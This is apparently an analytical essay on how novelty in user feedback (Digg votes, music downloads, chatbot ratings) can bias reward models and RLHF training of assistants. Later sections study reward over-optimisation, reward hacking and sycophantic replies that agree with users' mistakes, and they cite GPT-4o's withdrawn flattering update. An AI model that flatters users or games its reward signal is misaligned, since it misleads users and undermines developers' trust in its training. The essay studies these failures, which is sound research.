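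The best ordering also depended on how fast novelty faded. Wu and Huberman replaced the Digg curve with $r_t = e^{-0.4\,t^{\beta}}$ and varied $\beta$, which is 0.4 for Digg. Showing the newest first worked better when $\beta$ was above about 0.335, and showing the most popular first worked better when it was below. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.33 is enough to reverse the result, but it raises the novelty factor at three hours only from 0.04 to 0.11.

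They also derived an approximate rule for the switch. Let $P$ be the time a story takes to move down the whole page, $T$ the length of the simulation and $\bar a$ the average position factor. Showing the most popular stories first is better when

$$\bar a\int_P^{\infty} r_t\,dt \;>\; \log\frac{T}{P}$$

The left side is the growth still to come from a story that has already spent time $P$ on the page. The right side is what the site gains by repeatedly starting again with new stories. For Digg, with $P$ at 300 minutes and $T$ at 50,000, the left side is about 0.44 and the right side 5.1, so new stories should come first.

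These results concern how a site can collect the most votes. They do not show whether votes identify good stories, because all the simulated stories had the same average appeal.

### Popularity compared with quality

Testing whether popularity follows quality requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of them teenagers and young adults, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used each song's share of this group's downloads as their measure of its quality.

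The other participants could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues divided these participants at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, each with its own download counts. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the same song could succeed in one and fail in another.

All the songs had been on the site for the same length of time, and they seem to have been equally unfamiliar. Salganik and colleagues asked two music experts, who recognised none of the bands. They also surveyed participants about three other bands from the same source, and participants claimed to know two of these bands slightly less often than they claimed to know one the researchers had invented.

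Popularity still varied widely. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first experiment the site showed the songs in random order with their download counts, and in the second it put the most downloaded songs at the top. Ranking the songs by downloads made successful songs more successful, but also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Large differences in popularity can therefore arise from quality, early luck and the influence of other people's choices, without any difference in novelty.

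Real sites may track quality more closely. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, studied Reddit and Hacker News, where users vote on links. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article reached the same number of users and nobody could see how others had voted. The estimates came from votes recorded every ten minutes over two weeks in 2014. In the full model, the expected number of votes on article $i$ in the ten minutes from time $t$ is

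$$\exp\big(p_i^t + q_i + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age}_i^t + \beta_{\text{score}}\log S_i^t\big)$$

where $p_i^t$ is the effect of the article's position, $q_i$ its quality and $S_i^t$ its current score. Stoddard checked the method on the music experiment. Using downloads from the eight worlds, it predicted the songs' relative success in the independent group well, though it underestimated the totals.

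The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Mediocre articles rarely became the most popular. Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that made up the scores, so chance variation in the votes would shift both in the same direction, and the true correlations may be lower.

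Stoddard's data, from Hacker News and Reddit, also allow a better test of the effect of age than Digg's. Both sites rank articles by votes as well as age, so an old article with many votes can appear above a new one, and position is less closely tied to age. Adding age to a model that already included position and quality raised the share of variation it explained on Hacker News from 51% to 63%. On Reddit the change ranged from a gain of two percentage points to a loss of five. Age seems to have had a separate effect on Hacker News but little on Reddit.

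Early visibility greatly affected how many votes an article received. Stoddard looked at Hacker News articles that had entered the main ranking with exactly three votes within half an hour of submission. Those that happened to start on the first page ended with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second. Of about 5,000 submissions in the two weeks, only 1,500 entered the main ranking, and Stoddard could not estimate the quality of the rest, so the high correlations apply only to articles that had already received some attention.

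Good material sometimes became popular only when it was reposted. Stoddard looked at popular posts in Reddit's video section in 2012 and found that, among videos with over a million views on YouTube, only 59% had become popular on Reddit the first time someone posted them. The others were no longer new to the site when they succeeded, though they were probably still new to most voters.

In these studies, quality means how appealing an item is when all items are equally visible, and that depends on the audience. In Hogg and Lerman's 2009 data, a story's appeal to followers of earlier voters was only weakly related to its appeal to everyone else, with a rank correlation of 0.13. The studies also mostly measure appeal on first exposure. Salganik and colleagues found that downloads agreed closely with star ratings, so downloads reflected what people liked, but not settled approval, meaning whether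 people still liked a song after hearing it ten times. Quality in this sense is even further from usefulness, since a false story with an irresistible headline could score very well on Stoddard's measure.

### How much of the link survives

None of these studies measured usefulness, so the claim that popularity reflects novelty more than usefulness has no direct support. The evidence does support the narrower claim that people respond less to an item as it becomes familiar, and that votes counted at one moment therefore favour items that are new to the people seeing them. On Digg, this effect was probably considerably smaller than the curve for $r_t$ suggests.

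Novelty can change the ranking of items of the same age only if some kinds of item fade faster than others. If 8% of viewers vote for a joke at first and 4% later, while 6% vote for a repair guide throughout, the joke leads in the early data and the guide leads in the later data. Stoddard's regression, like the Digg model, excludes this possibility because it uses a single rate of decline for all articles on a site or in a Reddit community.

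## Where novelty can affect reactions to an assistant

The third link of the conjecture is that users favour new things when they react to an assistant, as Digg users did when they voted. Wu and Huberman's equation helps little here, because most of what it describes has no counterpart in a private chat.

A story on Digg collected votes from hundreds of people over a day, and in the model each vote helped to bring in others. An assistant's reply usually has one reader, who sees it seconds after the assistant writes it and gives it at most one thumbs-up. The thumbs-up doesn't show the reply to anyone else, and older replies don't compete with newer ones for a place on a page. Every reply is new when its reader first sees it, and the half-life of 69 minutes doesn't apply because a reply has no growing total of votes.

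Novelty fades for the features that replies have in common, such as the assistant's tone, its pet phrases or the model behind it. This fading depends on how many times a user has encountered those features, a factor the Digg model left out. Someone who opens the app ten times a day may tire of an opening line within days, while someone who opens it once a month may still like the same line a year later.

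Private chats are easier to study than Digg in one respect. A company can measure thumbs-ups per reply, and that rate can't fall because replies slid down a page or because most readers had already voted. Novelty can still affect the rate in at least five ways: users tire of a style, encounter a new model or feature, join or leave the service, lose the habit of rating replies, or follow a craze.

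### Tiring of a style

A user may at first like an assistant that opens every answer with "Great question!" but find it irritating by the end of the week. The best evidence for this kind of fading comes from a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, by adding a fixed pattern called a *steering vector* to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

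In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. A company that chose between the styles on first-day ratings would have picked the one people still preferred a month later, but overestimated its lead almost threefold.

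In helpfulness ratings, by contrast, the warm and cold versions averaged within a quarter of a point of each other, with no reliable change over the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the pleasure of a warm manner, while their view of its practical value did not change. Another comparison in the same trial complicates this conclusion. The team had randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics. The personal conversations were also more engaging at first and lost that lead, but their helpfulness ratings fell too, by 0.28 points a session relative to the political ones, or about five points over 20 sessions.

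All these ratings measure approval. The trial also came closer than most to measuring usefulness, because it tracked participants' mental health and social lives. The warm versions had no detectable effect on either.

Approval and the wish to return could also move in opposite directions. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants grew more attached to the assistant by this measure while liking it less. Such a user might give fewer thumbs-ups and still come back every day, so a company that trained on return visits would see no sign that approval had faded.

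### New models and features

When a company gives its assistant a voice that can sing, most of the positive ratings in the first weekend may come from people trying out the singing. A new model can have a similar effect on people who thought they knew how to use the old one.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with a public chat service between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what users asked for from how they phrased it, then measured how much each user's phrasing varied. Users settled into two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, though they kept bringing new kinds of tasks. Their early phrasing also tended to persist. Users who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

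The service offered GPT-3.5 from the start and added GPT-4 six months later. When 246 users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a newcomer's again. If people start exploring again with a new model, part of their exposure count should probably go back to zero too. The logs record use but don't show whether these users approved of the replies. These users also chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work to do.

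Launches don't reliably bring praise. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) draws on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities and uses a language model to label posts about particular AI models as positive, neutral or negative. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the positive share rose by 5.3 percentage points and the negative share fell by 10.5. After DeepSeek released R1, the positive share fell by 8.1 points and the negative share rose by 16. Many complaints about R1 came from people who couldn't reach its overloaded servers.

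Posts like these reflect public opinion of a product, including its price and outages, so they are a weak guide to whether someone will click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. Rahimzadeh and colleagues noted that some shifts, such as the one after Google's Gemini 2.5, lasted only a few weeks. A novelty effect would produce that pattern, but so would people moving on to other news.

### New users beside old ones

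The average reaction rate can change even if each user's own rate stays the same. Suppose new users give a thumbs-up to 8% of the replies they receive, and long-standing users to 5%. If new users receive a tenth of all replies, the overall rate is 5.3%. If a launch raises their share to half, the rate rises to 6.5%. If the company changed the assistant's style in the same week, the new style would seem to have raised approval by more than a fifth.

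The mix can change suddenly. In the Reddit data, posts that mentioned a single AI model, one of DeepSeek's, rose from 119 before R1's release to 2,253 in an equal period afterwards.

People also leave, and those who stay are not a random sample. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) examined records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. They grouped customers by the month they first used a model and counted how many were still active later. Most groups shrank quickly, but there were exceptions. For example, about 40% of customers who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active after five months.

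These groups of early adopters stayed longer than later arrivals. If they had come mainly for the novelty, they should have left sooner. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the models were the first to solve some problem these customers had. A few groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again, which the researchers interpret as people returning after trying the alternatives.

These figures measure only use. A customer may abandon a model they like because a cheaper one appears, and many of OpenRouter's customers are developers whose software sends requests automatically. But departures can hide a novelty effect in users' reactions. Once the people a model doesn't suit have left, the average rate of thumbs-up may rise even if each remaining user is slowly getting bored.

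Some differences between users who stay and those who leave appear very early. Zhu and colleagues found that users whose phrasing varied more in their first few conversations used the service for longer. They couldn't tell whether experimenting kept people interested or whether keener people both experimented more and stayed longer.

### Clicking less after settling in

A user may stop clicking the heart button without liking the replies any less. Someone who has just discovered the button might use it often for a few days, then go back to reading answers without reacting. In training data like Meta's, where a reply without a heart counts as 0, this looks the same as a loss of approval.

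The closest evidence is about use rather than clicks. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of a chatbot that commented on people's food diaries. One group received fixed messages, a second received the same messages reworded by a language model, and a third received reworded messages plus counselling from another language model. The table shows average use per person in the first and last weeks for the 81 people who finished.

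| Group | Messages sent | Conversations | Days of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 23.2 → 9.8 | 8.1 → 5.2 | 5.3 → 4.4 |
| Reworded messages | 24.3 → 10.2 | 7.7 → 5.6 | 5.3 → 4.7 |
| Rewording and counselling | 27.8 → 13.4 | 7.5 → 6.3 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

The number of messages fell by more than half in every group, while days of use hardly changed, which isn't surprising because Li and colleagues asked participants to use the chatbot at least five times a week and paid them in vouchers. Conversations shortened from roughly three messages to two. Boredom could explain this, but so could learning to get an answer in fewer steps. Frustration could too, since between a third and three fifths of each group reported that the chatbot had trouble understanding them. A company that used continued conversation as a measure of approval would count all three as falling approval.

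The trial also measured how well people kept to their dietary goals, which is close to a measure of usefulness. The language-model features did not consistently help people do this. That result does little to explain the fall in messages, which was just as steep in the group without those features.

If clicks drop equally on everything, the ranking of replies stays the same, as on Digg, but errors arise when a company compares replies from different times. Suppose it collects reactions to one style during users' first week and to a newer style during their fifth. The newer style will seem worse just because users click less by then.

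### Crazes

Many people may ask for the same kind of image for a couple of weeks, such as a portrait of their dog as a Renaissance duke. This case is the most like Digg, because the idea spreads from person to person and then people tire of it. The model of boredom and competition that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues fitted to hashtags could plausibly describe the number of requests.

The reactions remain in the training data after the craze ends. A company that gathers its data during that fortnight will have many hearts on dog portraits, which may be a poor guide to what the same users want in an ordinary month. A model trained on that data would be more likely to learn the shortcut that Nie and colleagues found at Meta, where a model could predict reactions from the kind of use alone. The craze would probably also bring in new users trying out the buttons, so novelty would affect reactions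 by several of these routes in the same week.

### Newness that is useful

Sometimes people ask a question because they want new information. A reply that mentions this morning's rail strike is better than one that gives last week's timetable, and a thumbs-up for it fairly reflects its value. The news is less useful to someone who has already heard it, so a decline in reactions doesn't prove that the early ones were mistaken.

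A better test is whether the reply would help someone who has already seen many like it. News of a strike helps a customer of ten years as much as a new one, while an opening joke mostly works on new customers. Many features would only partly pass this test. An assistant that has just learned to read handwriting will get some hearts because it deciphered a grandmother's letters and some because users are surprised that it can read handwriting at all.

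In the nutrition trial, new wording pleased people without adding anything they needed. Before the trial, 20 people compared the fixed messages with reworded ones that had the same content, and preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time. But over seven weeks, the group with reworded messages used the chatbot no more than the group with fixed ones, so a preference in a single comparison was a poor predictor of use. People may still have enjoyed the reworded messages more, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, Li and colleagues could easily have missed a small gain in use.

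### When exposure makes people like something more

People can also respond more strongly to a feature as they get used to it, which is called a *familiarity effect* or, among specialists in product experiments, "primacy". Participants in the UK trial who came to like the cold assistant more over time showed this effect.

A shorter trial found a similar rise in several ratings. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Ratings of its usefulness and competence each rose by 0.14 points a session, and feelings of closeness rose by 0.15. These ratings rose whether or not the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat, so people weren't giving higher marks to everything.

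The usefulness rating is still a form of approval, because nobody checked whether the advice had improved anyone's relationships. The increases may also not last. In the four-week trial, people's sense that the assistant understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The trials used different chatbots and questions, so their results may disagree for reasons unrelated to how long the trials ran.

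Users seem to have tired of older social chatbots quickly. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to get to know a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. By the end, the participants did not see it as a friend, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). *Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites another early experiment as a case of the novelty effect. In that experiment, interest in a task fell after only the second conversation with a chatbot, compared with a human partner. The first result is about approval, and the second is about interest, which is closer to approval than to usefulness.

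Use of more recent companions can last. Participants in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) generally stayed engaged between the first survey and the follow-up, and those who had interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to continue (odds ratio 1.95). But sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people who continued spent less time with other humans.

Lasting use of ChatGPT may also be a poor measure of its usefulness. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who spent longer on it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely, or who would have lost interest if they hadn't been asked to use it daily.

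### The return of GPT-4o

The best-known case of users preferring a familiar assistant began on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had withdrawn that spring. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

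Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion. About 13% described depending on it for work, for instance because the user had spent months learning its quirks and building prompts around them. Lai argues that OpenAI helped turn private complaints into an organised protest by removing the choice. The posts all used the hashtag and came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many users preferred GPT-5.

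Familiarity explains some of the preference for GPT-4o over GPT-5. Prompts that suited the old model worked less well on the new one, a problem that should shrink as people adapt. But some users thought GPT-5 was worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who complained about its reasoning and others who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Someone who likes a warm manner might have chosen GPT-4o even if both models had been new to them.

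Protesters had called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint with a clinical assessment and reported that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have been reacting partly to a departure from what they knew, although a measure of empathy could miss differences in tone that a daily user would notice. A cleaner test would show GPT-4o and a successor to people who had used neither.

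On Reddit, the negative share of posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5's release and the positive share fell by 3.5 points, the worst result for any OpenAI model in the data. After the next version, GPT-5.1, posts became less angry but not much more enthusiastic. OpenAI may have fixed what people disliked, or people may have got used to the change.

If thumbs-ups followed the same course as these posts, the first week's reactions to GPT-5 would have understated how much users approved of it once their reactions settled. A company that assumed novelty always inflates approval would then have adjusted the model's rating down instead of up.

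## How a novelty bias passes from reactions into the trained model

Training on first-week reactions doesn't always produce a worse assistant, because some kinds of novelty cancel out during training. Other kinds make a style look better than it is, and training then spreads that style to almost every reply. A simple formula for a single reaction helps distinguish the two.

### The parts of a reaction

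Let $k$ be a user's exposure count for a style, so that $k$ is 0 when the user first meets it. Suppose the chance that this user gives a thumbs-up to reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) \;=\; U(x,y) + b(x,y) + v(x,y)\,f(k)$$

$U$ is the approval that the reply gets for being useful. The *lasting bias* $b$ is approval that comes from something other than usefulness, such as a liking for flattery, and doesn't wear off. The last term is the novelty bonus, which equals $v$ when the user first meets the style and shrinks as $f(k)$ falls from 1 towards 0 with repeated exposure. Settled approval is $U + b$, the amount left after the bonus fades. A familiarity effect makes $v$ negative, so approval rises with exposure.

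In the example of warm praise for job applications, $v$ was 3 points and $U + b$ was 5. Adding these terms is a simplification because they may interact. For example, a charming new voice might distract a user from a wrong answer.

The reward model receives the conversation and the reply, but not $k$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a variable of this kind *hidden context*: it affects people's feedback, but the reward model has no access to it. One of their examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week. They show that a model fitted to numerical scores by least squares learns the average over the hidden context. The click loss does the same for thumbs-ups, so the predicted chance is

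$$\hat r(x,y) \;=\; U(x,y) + b(x,y) + v(x,y)\,\bar f$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f(k)$ over the reactions in the training data. If most of those reactions came from people who had just met the style, $\bar f$ is close to 1 and the reward model counts nearly the whole bonus as quality.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model can learn a bias from paid raters' changing state, and that later training can amplify it. Novelty is probably a smaller problem in raters' data than in users' data, because someone who compares hundreds of replies a week will tire of a pet phrase long before most customers do.

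Most prompts give no clue to how much the user has used the assistant, but some do, as when a user mentions trying the app for the first time. A reward model could learn from such clues that newcomers enjoy a style and regulars don't. Training would then produce an assistant that used the style mainly with newcomers, which might suit both groups.

### When every reply gets the same bonus

If the whole assistant is new and the excitement adds 8 points to the approval of every reply, the extra points cancel out in paired comparisons. Such comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

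A reward model trained on clicks does learn scores that are 8 points too high, but this doesn't change the assistant either. The policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty for drift is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all replies to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every term by $e^{c/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ removes the factor again.

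One popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the constant directly. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, got their best results with it when they trained chat models against a reward model. GRPO generates several replies to the same prompt and, in its usual form, turns each score $r_i$ into

$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

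Scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 give exactly the same values of $A_i$ as 0.58, 0.68 and 0.78.

The novelty bonus can still do harm when a company compares scores for different prompts. Nie and colleagues, for instance, kept the best candidate reply to a prompt only if its score passed a fixed threshold. If a company applied such a threshold to scores learned from clicks, a craze for dog portraits could raise the scores of all the portrait replies above it. The training set would then fill up with portraits, even though their scores relative to one another had not changed.

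### When one style gets the bonus

An invented example shows what happens when only one style is new. Users have known style A for a long time and approve of 60% of its replies. The new style B will settle at 57%, but it starts 8 points higher, at 65%, and the bonus halves every 5 exposures. A user who has met B $k$ times before approves of it with a chance, in per cent, of

$$57 + 8 \times 2^{-k/5}$$

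By the ninth encounter this is below 60, and from then on the user likes A better. The average over all encounters takes longer to drop below 60 because it includes the enthusiastic early reactions.

| Encounters with B per user | Approval at the last encounter | Average approval of B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | B |
| 5 | 61.6% | 63.2% | B |
| 10 | 59.3% | 61.6% | B |
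| 19 | 57.7% | 60.0% | B, barely |
| 20 | 57.6% | 59.9% | A |
| 50 | 57.0% | 58.2% | A |
| 100 | 57.0% | 57.6% | A |

A company that collects ten reactions per user chooses B, and one that collects a hundred chooses A, though both do the arithmetic correctly. Heavy users reach the twentieth encounter within days, but occasional users take months, so no fixed number of days is long enough for everyone.

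Which style wins can also depend on how the company weights its data. Suppose half of the users see B 5 times, the other half see it 100 times, and all of them react every time. If each reaction counts equally, B averages 57.9% and loses to A, because heavy users supply most of the reactions. If each user counts equally, B averages 60.4% and wins. People who leave after five replies do approve of B more. The error comes from using data that gives newcomers too much weight to predict how long-term users will react.

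Now suppose the feedback comes from paired comparisons, in which each user sees A and B side by side and always picks the style they like better at that moment. B wins the first eight comparisons and A wins all the later ones, so B leads until they tie at the sixteenth. The lead changes a little earlier than in the click data because comparisons record which style won but not by how much.

For the same reason, pairwise comparisons can make a small preference look large. After ten comparisons, B has won 80% of them, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 under the Bradley–Terry loss. Average approval rates of 61.6% and 60% correspond to a gap of only 0.07 under the click loss. Real people choose less consistently than the users in this example, so their comparisons would produce a smaller gap.

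Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two styles, a reward model trained on paired comparisons ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. They also proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always show how the styles rank by average approval. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), critics of the Borda count say it can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This could lower the ranking of a striking new style if enough of the people comparing it had already tired of it.

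### When the bonus comes with a new version

Suppose a company releases version 2 of its assistant. Version 2 is no better than version 1, but it writes shorter paragraphs and tends to end with a question. The release also adds a popular voice feature and attracts many new users, who click the feedback buttons more readily, so thumbs-ups rise.

The excitement in March was the same for every reply, but most replies with short paragraphs and closing questions date from that month. A reward model trained on pooled reactions from February and March can therefore predict the rise from these habits. It learns to score them highly although no user cared about them. Further training then makes the assistant's paragraphs even shorter and its questions more frequent.

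If everyone moved to version 2 of the assistant on the same day, no calculation on the logs can separate the quality of the new version from the excitement around it, because the release changed the assistant's habits and the users' mood at the same time. Pairwise comparisons avoid most of the problem if the same user sees both replies at the same moment, since excitement about the voice feature then affects both equally.

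An unpopular release produces the opposite error. If users had shown their anger at losing GPT-4o by clicking thumbs down on GPT-5, a reward model trained on those clicks could have learned to penalise harmless traits in GPT-5's responses.

### How training enlarges a small lead

In the invented example, B leads by 1.6 percentage points after ten exposures, but training can make the model choose B almost every time. Suppose the company uses the predicted chance of a thumbs-up as its reward. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$, where $r_B - r_A$ is 0.01635 before rounding.

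| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | B's share, starting from 50% | B's share, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 54% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 84% | 21% |
| 0.005 | 26 | 96% | 58% |
| 0.002 | 3,600 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The direction of the change depends only on which style scores higher, and its size depends on the gap divided by $\beta$. If reactions made up a tenth of the total reward and the two styles scored equally on the rest, a $\beta$ of 0.01 would have the same effect as 0.1 in the table. The size also depends on the starting share, because training can't spread a style that the assistant never produces.

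GRPO can enlarge a small gap between scores in another way. If four replies to a prompt differ only in style, and two score 0.600 while the other two score 0.616, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores into −1 and +1. A much larger gap would give the same result. In practice, replies also differ in other ways, which reduces the effect of style.

Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of amplification on replies that agree with users' mistakes. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They then used a different model to generate up to $N$ replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. A larger $N$ led to more agreement on questions where agreement had scored higher on average,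 and to more correction on the others.

Averages are a less reliable guide when optimisation is very strong, because a few answers with extreme scores then matter most. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. Two are common, with a 49% chance each, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third has a 2% chance and is the worst, but a superficial feature earns it the highest score. Strong optimisation therefore favours the rare bad answer, even though the reward model looks accurate on ordinary ones. An answer that uses a gimmick few users have seen could be one of these rare bad answers.

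*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality that people care about stops rising or falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. For best-of-N, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the gold score follows roughly

$$R \;=\; a\sqrt{K} - bK$$

apart from a constant. Here $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, $a$ measures how much real information the reward model contains, and $b$ (now just a number) measures how fast its errors take over. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, the score peaks at $K = 4$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. If $b$ doubles, the peak is only half as high, and it comes at the best of about 6. A company with a less accurate reward model should therefore stop optimising sooner.

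*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Over-optimisation also appears in direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward can't exceed

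$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among replies, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. The team then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger model. The best gain they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

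Unlike that noise, a novelty bonus pushes nearly all early reactions in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't average it out. With 1,000 independent reactions to each style in the invented example, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, and the company couldn't tell whether B's 1.6-point lead was due to chance. With 100,000 reactions to each, the standard error is 0.2 points, and the company would be almost certain that B was better, even though it would not be better in the long run.

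### Once the new style is everywhere

After training, nearly every reply is in style B, so users soon reach their twentieth encounter with it, when the novelty bonus has shrunk to about half a point. Approval ends up at 57%, three points lower than before the change. The reward model still scores B at 61.6% because its data came from people who were new to the style.

Reward models can go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024, and it did no better than chance on live chats that annotators rated in the next two months. The researchers attributed this to changes in the conversations and did not mention novelty.

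Retraining on fresh reactions would correct the score for B, but might favour another new style. Suppose style C settles at 56% approval and gets the same novelty bonus as B. It averages 60.6% over its first ten exposures, compared with B's settled 57%, so the company switches again. It would do the same for any new style with this bonus that settles less than 4.6 points below the current one. This includes better styles, so quality need not decline. But if styles D and E each settle one point lower again, the company will have recorded four launch gains totalling about 12.5 points while settled approval fell from 60% to 54%.

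The cycle requires a steady supply of new styles and a company that relies on early reactions. If the assistant still sometimes answers in style A, users who know both styles will prefer A, and retraining could bring it back. If users had half forgotten A by then, they might also rate it higher for a while because it would seem new again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining without this complication. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences, retrained the reward model and trained the assistant again. A fixed 7-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences in place of human judges. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never quite disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round.

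The best results came from keeping the data from all rounds and restarting from the original assistant each time. When the team continued from the latest assistant, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. But the simulated judge's reactions did not fade with repeated exposure. With human users, old data would preserve their first-week enthusiasm. If more than about 65% of the reactions to B came from its first ten exposures and the rest from users whose reactions had settled, B would still score above A.

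A company could test whether this cycle is occurring. If it is, each user's approval of a new style should fall as they encounter it more often, and people who join months later should start out as enthusiastic as the first users were. If everyone's approval drops in the same week regardless of exposure, a passing craze or a technical fault is a better explanation. The gains measured at successive launches should also add up to more than the long-run rise in approval, and if the two match, novelty has done no serious damage.

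Under the cycle, styles should also come and go, so a feature that grows stronger with every release is better explained by a lasting preference. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 from 1 to 10 on how much they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. The average rose by about 0.95 points a year.

This steady rise is evidence against novelty being the main reason assistants have become warmer, though averaging over so many models could hide cycles at individual companies. In the team's four-week trial, people liked moderately warm versions best and the warmest version less. If people simply prefer moderate warmth, assistants' warmth should rise and then level off, rather than fall again as it would if people got bored of it.

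### Taking the novelty out

If a company could estimate $v f(k)$ exactly and subtract it from every reaction, it would be left with $U + b$ and would still reward whatever people like for reasons other than usefulness.

The UK trial shows how hard it can be to tell novelty from a lasting bias. At the end of the trial, the warm versions still led by 4 points in engagement ratings. That lead could be a lasting preference, but it was shrinking by about 0.36 points a session and at that rate would disappear after about eleven more sessions.

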